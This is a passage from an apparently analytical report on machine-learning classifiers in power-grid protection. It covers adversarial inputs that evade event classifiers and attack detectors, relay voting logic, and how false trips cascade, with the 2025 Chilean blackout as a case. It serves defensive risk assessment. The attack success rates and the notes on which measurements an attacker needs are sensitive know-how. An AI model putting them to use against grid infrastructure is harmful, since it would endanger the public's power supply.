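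Perturbation sizes don't reflect the difficulty of timing an attack. In the studies that altered the model's input, researchers calculated each change from a complete recording. A live attacker would have to alter the beginning of a window before the rest of it had arrived. Inventing an event is easier to time, because the attacker can choose the moment and ordinary data are fairly predictable. To hide a line event, the attacker must wait for a real one, recognise it and respond almost at once. An oscillation that lasts for minutes gives the attacker time to observe it first, so it is probably the easiest real event to hide in practice as well as in theory.

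### Whether other checks would notice

A change that fools the classifier may still fail a bad-data test, which control centres use to find faulty readings by checking that measurements agree with one another. For example, the power flowing along a line depends on the voltages at its two ends, so an altered voltage may no longer match the reported power. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues limited the size of their changes but did not require the altered measurements to agree in this way.

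That requirement can make a large difference. Islam and Shihavuddin found that, on two simulated grids, the bad-data test flagged every set of measurements altered without regard to the physics, including those with only random noise added. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) concludes that attacks taken directly from image research are not effective against models in power systems, but adds that researchers have since designed versions that pass the test.

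A careful attacker can still do damage within the physical limits. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), physically feasible changes reduced an attack detector's score from 0.97 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect. This figure does not apply directly to event classifiers, which do a different job. A bad-data test helps an event classifier only if it covers the same PMU data and runs before anyone acts on the classifier's answer.

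Evidence is mixed on whether developers can make the classifier itself harder to fool. Niazazari and Livani retrained their model with altered examples, and the attack's success rate fell to 5 percent. But they tested the retrained model only on changes made with the attacker's original stand-in, so an attacker who adapted to the new model might do better. In the 2026 study, a detector retrained with feasible attacks caught only 53 percent of the altered windows.

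Another defence in that study, which smooths the model's response to small changes, resisted attack better but raised a false alarm in 9.1 percent of harmless windows. A similar defence in an event classifier could make real events harder to hide but also cause more false detections, even without an attacker.

None of these researchers measured what a wrong answer would do to the grid. Several simulated a grid to generate measurements, but they did not feed the classifier's answer back into the simulation, so a wrong label could not open a breaker, change a generator's output or lead an operator to respond. Biswal and colleagues write that a hidden fault could contribute to cascading failures, but they did not test this.

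### Whether an attacker would choose a simpler method

An attacker who can alter measurements from dozens of substations might do more harm by targeting other grid systems than by fooling the classifier. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) cites studies of attacks on automatic generation control, the system that adjusts power stations to keep frequency steady. Those attacks did not involve a classifier, yet they made frequency unstable and caused relays to trip.

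A real attack supports the objection. In December 2016, attackers opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off power to part of the city for about an hour. Analysts at the security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also meant to disable protective relays, so that equipment would be exposed when operators restored power, but that this part failed. The attackers did not need to fool a classifier to cause the outage because they could already command the breakers.

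Attackers also used more direct means in Poland in December 2025. SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026) reports that they tried to disrupt communication between renewable-energy equipment and distribution network operators, and to deploy destructive software. They did not cause widespread disruption. Money.pl's *Tak zatrzymali turbinę w polskiej elektrociepłowni. Pierwszy taki atak. Jest raport* (2026) reports that CERT Polska, Poland's national computer-emergency team, later found that attackers had stopped a turbine at a heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents. Neither article mentions machine learning.

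These cases suggest that an attacker who controls breakers or generators would gain little by fooling a classifier into a false trip. They are weaker evidence of what attackers would do if they had access to measurements but not commands. They also come from a period when, as far as published accounts show, few classifiers could control equipment, so attackers had little reason to target one.

The objection is weaker for masked faults. Opening a breaker or stopping a turbine soon attracts attention, but hiding an oscillation gives operators no reason to look. If the Dragos analysts are right about 2016, at least one group has already seen value in removing a safeguard before the grid needed it. But that group targeted the relays themselves, and there are also simpler ways to hide an event than fooling the classifier. An attacker who controls the whole PMU stream could cut it off, though operators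 would notice, or replace it with old normal data, which might deceive both the model and a person reading the curves.

An attacker with partial access gains the most from fooling the classifier. Bahwal and colleagues needed only 2 or 3 of 95 PMUs to reverse an answer, although their attacker knew the model completely. Falsifying the measurements for a whole region would require far more. For each place where someone might alter measurements, a utility can ask what that person could do without the classifier. The classifier adds little danger if the same access allows the person to open breakers, but it may add a good deal if the measurements would otherwise only be displayed on a screen.

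## Working out what happens when a classifier can trip or block a relay

Fooling a classifier changes one output, but a breaker may depend on several. Whether it opens depends on the logic that combines the classifier's output with those of the surrounding relays. An engineer can calculate the effect of that logic by multiplying a few probabilities if the devices make errors independently, but an attack can easily make their errors correlated.

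### Five ways to join a model to a relay

In this example, a relay and a model each miss 1 fault in 100 (a probability of 0.01) and each signal a fault in 1 of every 1,000 harmless disturbances (0.001). These are round numbers chosen for the arithmetic, not measurements. The example also assumes for now that a mistake by one device does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

The simplest arrangement lets the model trip the breaker alone, so the line has the model's own error rates.

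If either device can trip the breaker, a fault stays on the line only when both miss it. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. A false trip needs only one mistaken detection, so its chance is 1 − 0.999², or about 0.002.

If both devices must agree to trip, one miss is enough to leave the fault in place, and the chance of that rises to 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. A false trip now requires two mistakes at once, which has a chance of 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001.

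Giving the model a veto over the relay produces the same figures as requiring both to agree, as long as the model always gives an answer. If it gives none, for example because its computer has failed, a relay that needs the model's permission cannot trip, while a relay subject only to a veto trips as usual. An attacker can therefore block a relay that needs permission by cutting off the model, without having to fool it.

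Engineers already face this choice with the signals that relays at the two ends of a line send each other. Schweitzer and colleagues compared a scheme that needs a permissive signal for many of its trips with one that trips unless a blocking signal arrives. They estimated that the blocking scheme would fail to clear 2,122 faults per million promptly, against 2,562 for the permissive scheme, but would cause about twice as many mistaken trips. The schemes also used different communication equipment, so the logic does not explain the whole difference.

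The fifth arrangement adds another device and trips when any two of the three agree. If the third device has the same error rates, the chance of a missed trip is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

and the same calculation with 0.001 gives a false-trip chance of about 0.000003.

| Logic | Chance of a missed trip | Chance of a false trip | Devices to mislead for a false trip | Devices to mislead for a missed trip |
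|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.01 | 0.001 | The model | The model |
| Either can trip | 0.0001 | 0.002 | Either one | Both |
| Both must agree | 0.02 | 0.000001 | Both | Either one |
| Relay, with a model veto | 0.02 | 0.000001 | Both | Either one |
| Two of three must agree | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | Any two | Any two |

Two-of-three voting does well on both kinds of error, but it costs more. Schweitzer and colleagues put the relays, engineering and wiring at about $50,000, compared with $21,000 for a basic scheme. Voting also works properly only if the devices are about equally sensitive. Suppose a utility adds a classifier to detect high-resistance faults that its two existing relays miss. If a trip requires two votes, the classifier can't cause one by itself, and the utility will gain nothing from its extra sensitivity.

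### When the attacker controls only the model's answer

The error rates in the table cover only accidental mistakes. If an attacker can control the model's output, those rates no longer apply, and the calculation has to treat the attacker's chosen output as certain.

Suppose the attacker makes the model report "no fault" during a real fault. If either device can trip, the relay still clears the fault 99 times in 100. If both must agree, or the model has a veto, the breaker stays closed every time. With two-of-three voting, the two remaining relays must both detect the fault, so the chance of a missed trip rises from 0.0003 to 0.02.

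Suppose the attacker makes the model report "fault" on a healthy line. If either device can trip, the line disconnects at once. If both must agree, the relay also has to be wrong, which happens 1 time in 1,000. Under voting, a mistake by either of the two remaining relays is enough, so the chance of a false trip is 0.002, nearly 700 times the figure in the table. Voting loses much of its advantage here, but it is the only multi-device arrangement in which the model's wrong answer cannot by itself cause a false trip or block a real one.

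### When one altered measurement reaches every device

Multiplying error rates is valid only for independent mistakes. In general, the chance that devices A and B are both wrong is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(B given A), the probability that device B is wrong when device A is wrong, equals B's ordinary error rate if the devices are independent. But if both use the same current measurement and someone alters it, B may be almost certain to be wrong whenever A is.

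Even a rare shared error can cause more false trips than all other errors combined. Suppose a false measurement misleads both devices in 1 of every 10,000 harmless disturbances. When both must agree, the chance of a false trip rises about a hundredfold, from 0.000001 to about 0.0001. When either can trip, it rises only from 0.0020 to 0.0021. The shared error therefore most weakens the arrangement that seemed safest against false trips. These averages are little guide during an actual attack, because the altered measurement might mislead every device for as long as the attack lasts.

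Schweitzer and colleagues calculated how much shared equipment weakens voting, counting only accidental failures. The table converts their results, which assume ordinary testing when the equipment is installed.

| Protection | Faults not cleared in time, per million | Mistaken trips per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scheme | 2,562 | 23 |
| Two full schemes, either can trip | 168 | 27 |
| Two of three, nothing shared | 160 | 0.9 |
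| Two of three, two schemes share a power supply | 220 | 2.9 |
| The same two also share a communication channel | 1,120 | 6.6 |
| The same two also share measuring transformers | 1,464 | 10 |

In the best case, nearly all of the 160 failures come from breakers that do not interrupt the current, and no voting rule can prevent these failures. With all three kinds of sharing, mistaken trips are 11 times as frequent as with fully separate equipment. The researchers estimated some of the component failure rates behind these figures, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact values.

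Devices that take separate measurements can still fail together. Schweitzer and colleagues identify errors in settings or design as the most common failures that affect several relays at once. Three devices running copies of one trained model would have the same weaknesses, and an attacker who could reach all their inputs might fool them all in the same way. Cheng, Yu and Follum found that an input change prepared for one PMU classifier usually failed on a classifier of a different design. A second device that works on a different principle is therefore likely to help more than a second copy of the model.

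### A model that checks a differential relay

In one proposed use of machine learning, the relay and the model use all the same measurements. Saber, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Detection in Differential Relays*, tested how well such a model resists attack.

The differential relay in their study receives the current measurement from its own end of the line over copper wires, and the measurement from the far end over a communication link. From these it calculates two quantities:

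difference = |i₁ + i₂|

restraint = |i₁| + |i₂|

where i₁ and i₂ are the currents flowing into the line at each end. On a healthy line, i₂ equals −i₁ and the difference is zero. The relay trips when the difference reaches a threshold that rises with the restraint, which allows for larger measurement errors at higher currents. With the settings in the study, a healthy line carrying 200 amperes has a restraint of 400 amperes and a threshold of 130.

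A false measurement from the far end can create a large difference on a healthy line. Researchers have therefore proposed adding a model to check the relay's decision. When the relay detects a fault, the model classifies the same measurements as a real fault or as injected data. The relay trips only if the model classifies them as a real fault.

Saber and colleagues tested four types of neural network as the checker. They simulated a small medium-voltage grid to generate 25,560 real faults and 23,040 cases of injected data, and kept a fifth of these examples for testing. Each example covered four cycles of the current, or about 67 milliseconds. All four networks accurately distinguished faults from ordinary injected data.

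The researchers then assumed an attacker who could alter the far-end measurements but not the local ones. The attacker understood the relay's logic and had either obtained the model or learned enough to copy it. An attack succeeded only if the altered data both tripped the relay and passed the checker as a real fault.

| Type of network | Injected data accepted as a real fault | Time to check one event |
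|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, the simplest design | 99.7% | 0.76 ms |
| Long short-term memory network, designed for sequences | 50.1% | 1.37 ms |
| Convolutional network, which detects local patterns | 35.3% | 0.77 ms |
| Residual network, a deeper design | 9.8% | 1.04 ms |

Earlier papers had recommended the multilayer perceptron for this job, so a utility might well have chosen the design that gave the worst result. Simple multiplication would have been badly misleading here because it treats a mistake by the checker as unlikely even when the relay is already wrong, and in this test the perceptron was wrong almost every time.

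The attacks could change the data by half the highest value in the recording or more. A person studying the curves might notice such changes, but not in the milliseconds before a trip. The simulation included no separate test for bad data, which might have caught some of the attacks. But the researchers used only one simple type of attack, so 9.8 percent isn't an upper limit for the residual network.

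Saber and colleagues then retrained all four networks with altered examples labelled as attacks. The retrained networks detected altered data much better and still recognised real faults accurately. The same method produced the retraining examples and the attacks in this second test, so the improvement may not extend to attacks produced by other methods.

The delay from the check is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the relay takes 25 to 33 milliseconds to detect a fault and the check adds less than 1.4 milliseconds. In a real-time simulator, one retrained model raised its alarm in under 2 milliseconds. A working installation would have to handle lost data and timing errors between the two ends of the line, which the researchers did not simulate.

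### Losing a defence and blocking a real trip

If 1,000 injections each meet the relay's trip condition, all 1,000 trip the line when there is no checker. Given the attack success rates, about 997 trip it when the perceptron is the checker, and about 98 when the residual network is. Even the weakest checker leaves the line no more exposed to false trips than it was before, unless the utility trusts the checker enough to relax other safeguards, such as the security of the communication link.

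The opposite mistake, classifying a real fault as injected data, creates a new danger because the model blocks a trip that the relay would have made correctly. The fault then remains until another relay or the slower backup protection clears it. Saber and colleagues altered only injected data and left the fault recordings unchanged, so their results do not show how easily an attacker could cause this mistake.

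The checker can also block real trips when nobody is attacking. If 1,000 lines each had three faults a year and the checker wrongly rejected 1 percent of them, it would block 30 correct trips every year. It would help only if someone injected false data. A utility should therefore require a separate error rate for real faults.

The training data contain real faults with true measurements and healthy lines with false ones, but they also leave out false measurements during a real fault. In that case, "injected data" would be a correct classification, but blocking the trip would be wrong. More accurate classification would not solve this problem, because the error is in the rule that turns the classification into an action.

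A safer rule would transfer the decision to a relay that uses only local measurements, such as a distance relay, whenever the checker raises an alarm. False data from the far end would then not affect the decision, and the local relay could still trip for a real fault. Protection would be somewhat less sensitive during the alarm, since differential relays are better at detecting high-resistance faults. The utility would also have to test this arrangement, which was not part of the study.

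### A detector trained without examples of attacks

A checker trained on known attacks may fail to recognise a new kind. An autoencoder doesn't need examples of attacks. It compresses a stretch of measurements into a smaller set of numbers, then rebuilds the measurements from those numbers. It rebuilds data similar to its training data well and unfamiliar data poorly, so a large error raises an alarm.

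Khaw, Abiri Jahromi and colleagues (2024), in *Evasive attacks against autoencoder-based cyberattack detection systems in power systems*, used a simulated power station with four transmission lines to test an autoencoder that detects cyberattacks. The attacks targeted an overcurrent relay, which trips when current exceeds a set level. Two simple types of attack made the current appear too high, and each tripped a line. The autoencoder detected both types with no misses or false alarms.

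The researchers then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the autoencoder. The altered measurements still exceeded the relay's setting and evaded the detector every time. The attacker did not need recordings from the target substation. But knowledge of the model alone was not enough, because the attack failed when the researchers started with crude false data.

Khaw and colleagues consider well-known attack methods from image research ineffective in industrial control systems, but Saber and colleagues used one successfully. The type of detector may explain the difference. An attacker has to move the data across one boundary to fool a classifier, but has to produce a recording that an autoencoder can rebuild closely in full to fool that type of detector. This could make autoencoders harder to fool with simple methods, but neither study compared the two detectors under the same attack.

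The autoencoder in this study outputs an alarm. If the alarm goes only to people, it comes too late to prevent an overcurrent trip, so the line disconnects whether or not the attack fools the detector. If the attack does fool the detector, the false trip looks like a real fault, and operators might send a crew to search the line for damage while the attacker still has access to the measurements.

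If a utility connected the alarm to block the relay, the autoencoder could also cause missed trips. The alarm means only that the data are unfamiliar, so a rare but genuine type of fault might trigger it. Retraining is also a less straightforward remedy because, as Khaw and colleagues point out, the usual approach relies on labelled examples, which an autoencoder does not use.

### Letting a model change the voting rule

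A model can also influence a relay without classifying individual faults. In an adaptive voting scheme that Bernabeu developed at Virginia Tech with Thorp and Centeno, a model sets how many relays must agree before a line trips. Bernabeu (2009), in *Methodology for a Security-Dependability Adaptive Protection Scheme based on Data Mining*, argues that the best balance between security and dependability depends on the state of the grid. A grid with spare capacity can tolerate losing a healthy line better than a fault that the primary protection fails to clear, but on a stressed grid one unnecessary trip might start a chain of further failures.

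The scheme uses three relays on one important line. According to project slides from CIEE (2013), the California Institute for Energy and Environment, any one of them can normally trip the line. Under stress, two of the three must agree. With the error rates used earlier, and assuming independence, the change has these effects:

| Grid label | Relays needed to trip | Chance of a missed trip | Chance of a false trip |
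|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Any one of three | 0.000001 | 0.003 |
| Stressed | Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |

Voting makes false trips 1,000 times less likely and missed trips about 300 times more likely. Bernabeu describes the safe setting slightly differently, with a single relay controlling the trip. Missed trips would then occur at the single-device rate of 0.01 and false trips at 0.001.

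A decision tree assigns the label through a series of yes-or-no tests on PMU measurements. One test might be whether the current on a certain line is above a threshold. Bernabeu trained the trees on thousands of simulated operating states of the Californian grid. For each state, he simulated a fault together with the mistaken loss of the important line. If the power flow calculation then had no solution, he labelled the original state "stressed". Otherwise, he labelled it "safe". The trees for winter and summer conditions each misclassified about 1 percent of cases.

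Bernabeu did not test deliberate attacks, but the table shows what a wrong label would do. If an attacker makes a stressed grid appear safe, nothing disconnects immediately, but any one of the three relays can then trip the line by mistake when the grid most needs it. The mistake might come from what Bernabeu calls a hidden failure, a relay defect that has no effect until another event exposes it. He cites an analysis of outage reports in which hidden failures played a part in more than 70 percent of cascading outages, though these were defects in protection equipment rather than attacks on a learned model.

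If the attacker makes a safe grid appear stressed, a single relay can no longer clear a fault on its own. This matters most when one relay is already out of service or two share a faulty measurement, because the remaining relay may detect the fault and still be outvoted. The grid has more spare capacity because it is actually safe, but the line's protection is less dependable than it would be without the adaptive scheme.

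A false "safe" label probably carries the greater risk of a wide outage, although it only returns the line to its normal protection. A false "stressed" label makes the line harder to trip, but much less so than a fooled checker does. The checker can block a correct trip by itself, whereas the voting model only raises the number of relays needed to trip the line from one to two.

The model is deliberately limited to choosing between two voting rules that engineers have already approved. It cannot issue a trip command, because Bernabeu's design principles keep wide-area measurements from intervening directly in high-speed protection. *Practical Implementation of a Security-Dependability Adaptive Voting Scheme Using Decision Trees*, a later Virginia Tech thesis, reports working hardware and software versions that need only a few PMUs. Using so few makes the scheme cheaper to build, but it also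 means that a single altered measurement could change the label if its true value is close to a threshold.

The label describes the state of the grid, which usually changes much more slowly than a fault develops. Operators therefore have time to compare the label with the power flows on their SCADA displays, and a utility could require a second set of measurements to confirm any change in the label before the relays adopt the new rule.

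## Tracing a false trip through the grid

When a breaker opens on a healthy line, the power the line was carrying moves to other paths almost at once. The physical effect is the same whether a fooled classifier, a defective relay or a technician's mistake opened the breaker. So engineers can trace the effect with the methods they already use for ordinary line outages, and past false trips are good evidence of what could follow.

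### Where the power goes

Just after a line opens, power stations still produce about as much power as before and customers still use about as much, so the power the line was carrying has to take other routes. It divides among them mainly according to their impedance, with the largest share taking the route with the lowest impedance.

Suppose three equal lines, each rated at 800 MW, together carry 1,500 MW from a group of power stations to a city, so each carries 500 MW. If one line trips falsely, the other two carry 750 MW each, or 94 percent of their rating. If two trip at once, the last line carries all 1,500 MW, or 188 percent of its rating.

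The angle between the two ends of the corridor also widens. The power that a corridor carries is approximately

P = V₁V₂ sin δ / X

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, δ is the angle between them, and X is the reactance of the path, the part of its impedance that matters most on a high-voltage line. Losing one of three equal lines raises X by half, so sin δ must also rise by half to carry the same power. An angle of 10 degrees becomes about 15 degrees, or 31 degrees if only one line is left. The angle overshoots before it settles, which makes the power on the remaining lines swing back and forth.

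Voltage tends to fall at the receiving end. Lines absorb reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage, in proportion to the square of the current they carry. In this example, the corridor absorbs 1.5 times as much after one trip and three times as much after two. If generators and capacitor banks near the city cannot supply the extra reactive power, the voltage there drops.

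Other relays may then respond. When the current on the last line triples, the ratio that a distance relay calculates falls to a third, or lower if the voltage has dropped too. A relay set to detect distant faults could wrongly identify this as a short circuit. Ten, Yamashita and colleagues (2018), in *Impact Assessment of Hypothesized Cyberattacks on Interconnected Bulk Power Systems*, describe another way for outages to spread. Overcurrent protection disconnects an overloaded line before heat damages it, and the power moves to neighbouring circuits that may also be close to their limits. Engineers call such a chain of outages a cascade.

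### Why one false trip is usually tolerable

N-1 operation is designed to withstand the loss of one line, including a loss caused by a false trip. A false trip is milder than some of the losses operators prepare for, because no short circuit lowers the voltage first.

With n equal lines, each rated at R, operators can send at most (n − 1) × R while remaining N-1 secure. For the three lines this limit is 1,600 MW, so a transfer of 1,500 MW is acceptable. After one false trip the limit falls to 800 MW. Nothing is overloaded yet, but operators must restore the line or reduce the transfer by 700 MW before the grid can withstand another loss. Ten and colleagues cite a NERC requirement to return to a secure state within 30 minutes.

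Several conditions can remove the margin.

| Condition | Flow after the false trip | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines carrying 1,500 MW, one trips | 750 MW on each of two lines | 94% |
| Heavy transfer of 1,800 MW, one trips | 900 MW on each of two lines | 113% |
| One line out for maintenance, transfer still 1,500 MW, one trips | 1,500 MW on one line | 188% |
| Three lines carrying 1,500 MW, two trip together | 1,500 MW on one line | 188% |
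| Three lines carrying 1,500 MW, one trips and a defective relay then trips another | 1,500 MW on one line | 188% |

Operators normally prevent the heavy-transfer and maintenance cases by limiting the flow in advance. They have less protection against simultaneous trips and further failures, since the N-1 limit assumes that the other lines stay in service.

One wrong answer from a classifier can disconnect several lines. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data*, a 2017 analysis of real outage records, points out that a fault on a breaker or a busbar (the conductor in a substation where lines meet) can cause several outages because of how substations are protected. If a classifier that protects a busbar falsely reports a fault, it could therefore disconnect every line attached to that busbar. For each classifier output, a utility should list the breakers it can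 open, then calculate the power flows with all of them open.

### Chile, 25 February 2025

A false trip of two circuits blacked out almost all of Chile in 2025. The blackout involved no attack and no learned model. Reuters' *Chile Power Outage Plunges Capital Into Darkness, Hits Major Copper Mines* (2025) reports that the interior minister dismissed speculation about a cyberattack, and the relays that tripped were conventional differential ones.

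That afternoon the north of the country was sending solar and wind power to the south, where most of the demand was. *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025) describes the conditions before the blackout. Velar manages electrical studies at the Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional, which operates the national grid. Generation was about 11,700 MW, 72 percent of it wind and solar. A two-circuit 500 kV line owned by the company InterChile carried 1,800 MW south. The total north–south flow was 2,114 MW, which implies that the weaker parallel 220 kV lines carried only about 300 MW. The system was stable and met the N-1 criterion.

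At 13:35 InterChile had reported the failure of a communications module used by the differential protection in one of the two sets of relays on each circuit. The other set was working normally over a backup channel. According to AméricaEconomía's *ISA InterChile caused a mega-outage with an uninformed maneuver* (2025), the operator kept the grid running normally because the protection was redundant and InterChile had not warned that it might misoperate. The working second set was a good reason to expect that the relays would still clear a real fault, but it didn't prevent a false trip, because either set could open the breakers by itself.

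InterChile staff then tried to restore the channel. The operator later said they had not informed its dispatch centre or obtained a work permit. The official failure analysis, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), puts the trip at 15:15:41, while the relays were resynchronising. The differential protection opened both circuits although neither had a fault.

InterChile had not established the exact mechanism when the analysis appeared in March 2025, but differential protection in general is sensitive to timing because it compares two current measurements that must be taken at the same instant. On a 50 Hz grid, a one-millisecond error shifts one measurement by 18 degrees. The relay then calculates a difference of 2 sin 9°, or about 31 percent of the line current, on a healthy line.

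With both circuits open, the 1,800 MW moved to the 220 kV lines, and power swung back and forth across them. The protection on those lines responded to the swings and opened the lines too. Velar reports that north and south were completely separated 1.6 seconds after the first trip. One end of one 500 kV circuit had reclosed automatically after 1.3 seconds, but the other end was still open, so this did not reconnect the grid.

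The south had about 70 percent of the system and too little generation. Its frequency fell from the normal 50 Hz, steadied briefly at about 48.5 Hz, then dropped to 47.5 Hz, the level at which Chilean rules allow generators to disconnect. More generators disconnected, and the south collapsed four to five seconds after the separation.

The north had too much generation, and its frequency rose to 51.6 Hz. An automatic scheme disconnected about 680 MW of generation, and the power stations' own protection disconnected another 603 MW. That brought the frequency back within limits, but voltage remained high, and few devices were available to lower it. After about four minutes, overvoltage protection opened busbars at several substations. This disconnected about 275 MW of demand and a device that had been working at full capacity to hold the voltage down. Voltage then rose above 120 percent of normal,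 another 636 MW of generation tripped, and the north collapsed as well.

According to the failure analysis, the system lost all 11,066 MW of demand. Cooperativa's *El 25F nunca debió haber ocurrido y no debe volver a repetirse* (2026) reports that 98 percent of the population was without power.

A calculation of line loadings would have identified the 220 kV corridor as the weak point but not shown the rest of the sequence, because the southern collapse depended on frequency and the northern one on voltage. To trace a false trip this severe, engineers need a simulation of the first seconds and minutes that includes the settings of generators and automatic schemes.

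### Whether the Chilean blackout was avoidable

Losing both circuits took the grid beyond what N-1 operation covers, but it did not make a blackout inevitable. Velar compares the frequency and voltage recorded in the south with a simulation in which all the protection works correctly. In the simulation, the south remains stable and there is no blackout. Velar also reports that Chilean universities ran simulations and found that the blackout could have been avoided if every generator had complied with the grid code and load shedding had worked properly.

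The most damaging failure was probably the premature loss of 1,450 MW of generation in the south. The schemes that automatically shed load when frequency falls also missed their target, by about 220 MW according to the failure analysis. That figure was preliminary because some companies had not yet supplied their data.

Part of the shortfall came from solar plants on local networks. When a scheme disconnects an area that is producing more power than it uses, the grid loses generation instead of demand. This happened on several companies' networks and removed about 83 MW of generation just when the south needed more.

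Velar, Espinoza and two colleagues at the operator later simulated the event in more detail. *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout* (2026) concludes more cautiously that a total collapse "could likely have been avoided" if generators and automatic schemes had met existing requirements. The operator has an interest in this conclusion, because it places much of the responsibility on other companies and the authorities had fined the operator's directors. Peña (2026), in *Apagón del 25F*, reports that an appeals court sided with the directors in November 2026, finding that the risk went beyond what they could reasonably have foreseen. Because of the operator's interest, the university simulations are valuable support, although they too depend on how well the models represent the real equipment.

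Some customers would have lost power even if the blackout had been avoided. The south had just lost about 2,100 MW of imports, and the load-shedding schemes were meant to disconnect up to about 2,700 MW of demand. A successful response to the same false trip could therefore have cut off close to a quarter of the country's demand, though for much less time.

A classifier with authority to trip both circuits could cause the same first step, and so could two copies of a model that someone fooled in the same way. The harm that followed would depend on equipment unrelated to the classifier, such as generators and load-shedding schemes, and a utility that assumes all of it will behave as specified will underestimate that harm.

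### Defects that appear only during a disturbance

The Chilean failure analysis found that protection at one small power plant had operated incorrectly, disconnecting the plant at 48.5 Hz. Other plants disconnected at 47.5 Hz. Nobody would notice such an error in ordinary operation, when frequency stays close to 50 Hz. Bernabeu calls this kind of error a hidden failure.

In *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (1996), Phadke and Thorp drew attention to the problem using NERC's reports of significant disturbances from 1984 to 1988. Relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75 percent of the major ones. Often, a relay had a defect that went undetected until a nearby fault, an overload or a reversal of power flow exposed it. The relay then tripped a healthy line when the grid was already under strain. Chen, Thorp and Dobson (2005) found the same pattern in many of the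 incorrect relay operations during the summer 1996 disturbances in western North America.

Gao, Thorp and Hou (2013) use a stricter definition in *Case Studies*. The defect must be permanent, and it must make a relay wrongly remove equipment "as a direct consequence of another switching event". By this definition, a relay that trips at random, without another switching event, does not have a hidden failure. The definition suits this problem because a false trip caused by a classifier is itself a switching event that could expose defects in other relays.

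The defect may be a failed component, a bad connection or a wrong setting. Gao and colleagues trace most hidden failures to maintenance, such as when staff forget to return a test switch to its original position or to restore the correct settings. Digital relays test themselves, but these tests are only about 80 percent effective, and they do not check whether the settings suit the grid.

A defect matters only if the disturbance is close enough to expose it. *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures*, a Virginia Tech thesis, calls the area where this can happen the region of vulnerability. Its size depends largely on the relay's settings, so a relay set to detect faults two substations away has a larger region than one that covers only its own line. The thesis also presents a way to rank these regions by importance. Phadke and Thorp propose using a similar index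 to decide which relays most need extra digital equipment to supervise them.

The three-line example shows how much a hidden failure could add to the risk. Suppose each of the two remaining relays has a 1 percent chance of a defect that makes it trip when current suddenly rises. After one false trip, the chance that at least one more line trips wrongly is

1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02

About one false trip in 50 would then overload the last line or disconnect the whole corridor. The 1 percent is an assumption, and the real figure varies by relay. A utility could reduce it by testing the relays around any line that a classifier can trip.

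Gao and colleagues write that relay misoperations, particularly those due to hidden failures, cause nearly 70 percent of double outages. This figure and the 75 percent from Phadke and Thorp are the shares of serious events to which relays contributed. The probability that a false trip leads to a serious event must be much lower, because utilities routinely record misoperations and widespread blackouts are rare.

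A classifier could also have a hidden failure. If its training data contain few examples of the sudden change in current after a neighbouring line opens, it might classify that change as a fault. An attacker would then need to mislead only one model, because the resulting disturbance could make a second one trip even if the second model's measurements were not altered.

### Simulating several false trips at once

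Engineers can simulate the loss of every line in turn, but the number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all. The number of ways to choose k elements from N is

N! / [k!(N − k)!]

| Grid | Single losses | Pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 substations | 30 | 435 | 4,060 |
| 12,706 lines and transformers | 12,706 | About 81 million | About 342 billion |

*Cyber-Induced Risk Modeling for Microprocessor-Based Relays in Substations* (2018) gives a figure of 4,060 for a small test grid and says it becomes much larger when engineers consider individual relays instead of whole substations. At one second per simulation, testing every pair in the larger grid would take more than two and a half years on a single computer.

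The larger grid comes from *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests* (2019), which uses an artificial network laid out over 11 western US states. The researchers adjusted it so that none of the 12,706 single outages would start a cascade, so that result is not evidence that real grids are equally secure. They then searched for sets of outages that would cause a cascading blackout, defined as one in which customers lost at least 5 percent of total demand. Their simulator uses an approximation that leaves out voltage, so it would not have reproduced the way northern Chile collapsed.

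The loss of two branches can start a cascading failure. *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (2014) describes two such cascades, one on a 39-bus grid and one on a 2,383-bus grid. On the larger grid, the outages came slowly at first and then accelerated, and their path was not easy to predict. Some places with low voltage or frequency were far from the original outages. Operators might therefore have time to act early in such a cascade but find it hard to tell where to act.

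Location can matter more than the number of substations lost. In one scenario in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022), the outages stayed within Washington, DC. In another, the loss of a single critical substation outside the city caused widespread outages. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times because they included random hidden failures. Losing one substation can disconnect every line that meets there, so it can amount to several contingencies.

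*Cyber attacks on protective relays in digital substations* describes a simulated attack in which several relays tripped falsely and a blackout followed. The attack did not involve fooling a classifier, so it is evidence about what several false trips could do, but not about whether someone could induce them that way.

These cascades show what is possible, but not what share of all combinations would cascade. That share would also change through the day with the power flows. Ten and colleagues similarly note that a substation's importance varies with how heavily the system is loaded. A smaller calculation is more useful to a utility than a general percentage. The utility can list the sets of breakers that one classifier, or several copies of it, could open together, then simulate those sets at high and low transfers and with typical maintenance outages.

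Outage records suggest that scattered trips are more dangerous than adjacent ones. In the 2017 analysis of historic data, further outages followed 25 percent of separated initial line outages, compared with 16 percent of connected ones. Weather may explain part of the difference, since a storm that damages lines in several places is likely to damage more lines. Even so, the figures are a reason to test combinations of distant lines, particularly if the same model protects all of them.

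### How quickly a false trip can be reversed

A false trip leaves the line undamaged, so in the best case automatic reclosing restores it in about a second. This works only if both ends close and the false signal has ended. If the classifier still classifies the signal as a fault, it may trip the line again. Some protection schemes also block automatic reclosing after certain kinds of trip, and a synchronism check can keep a breaker open if the phase angle across it is too large.

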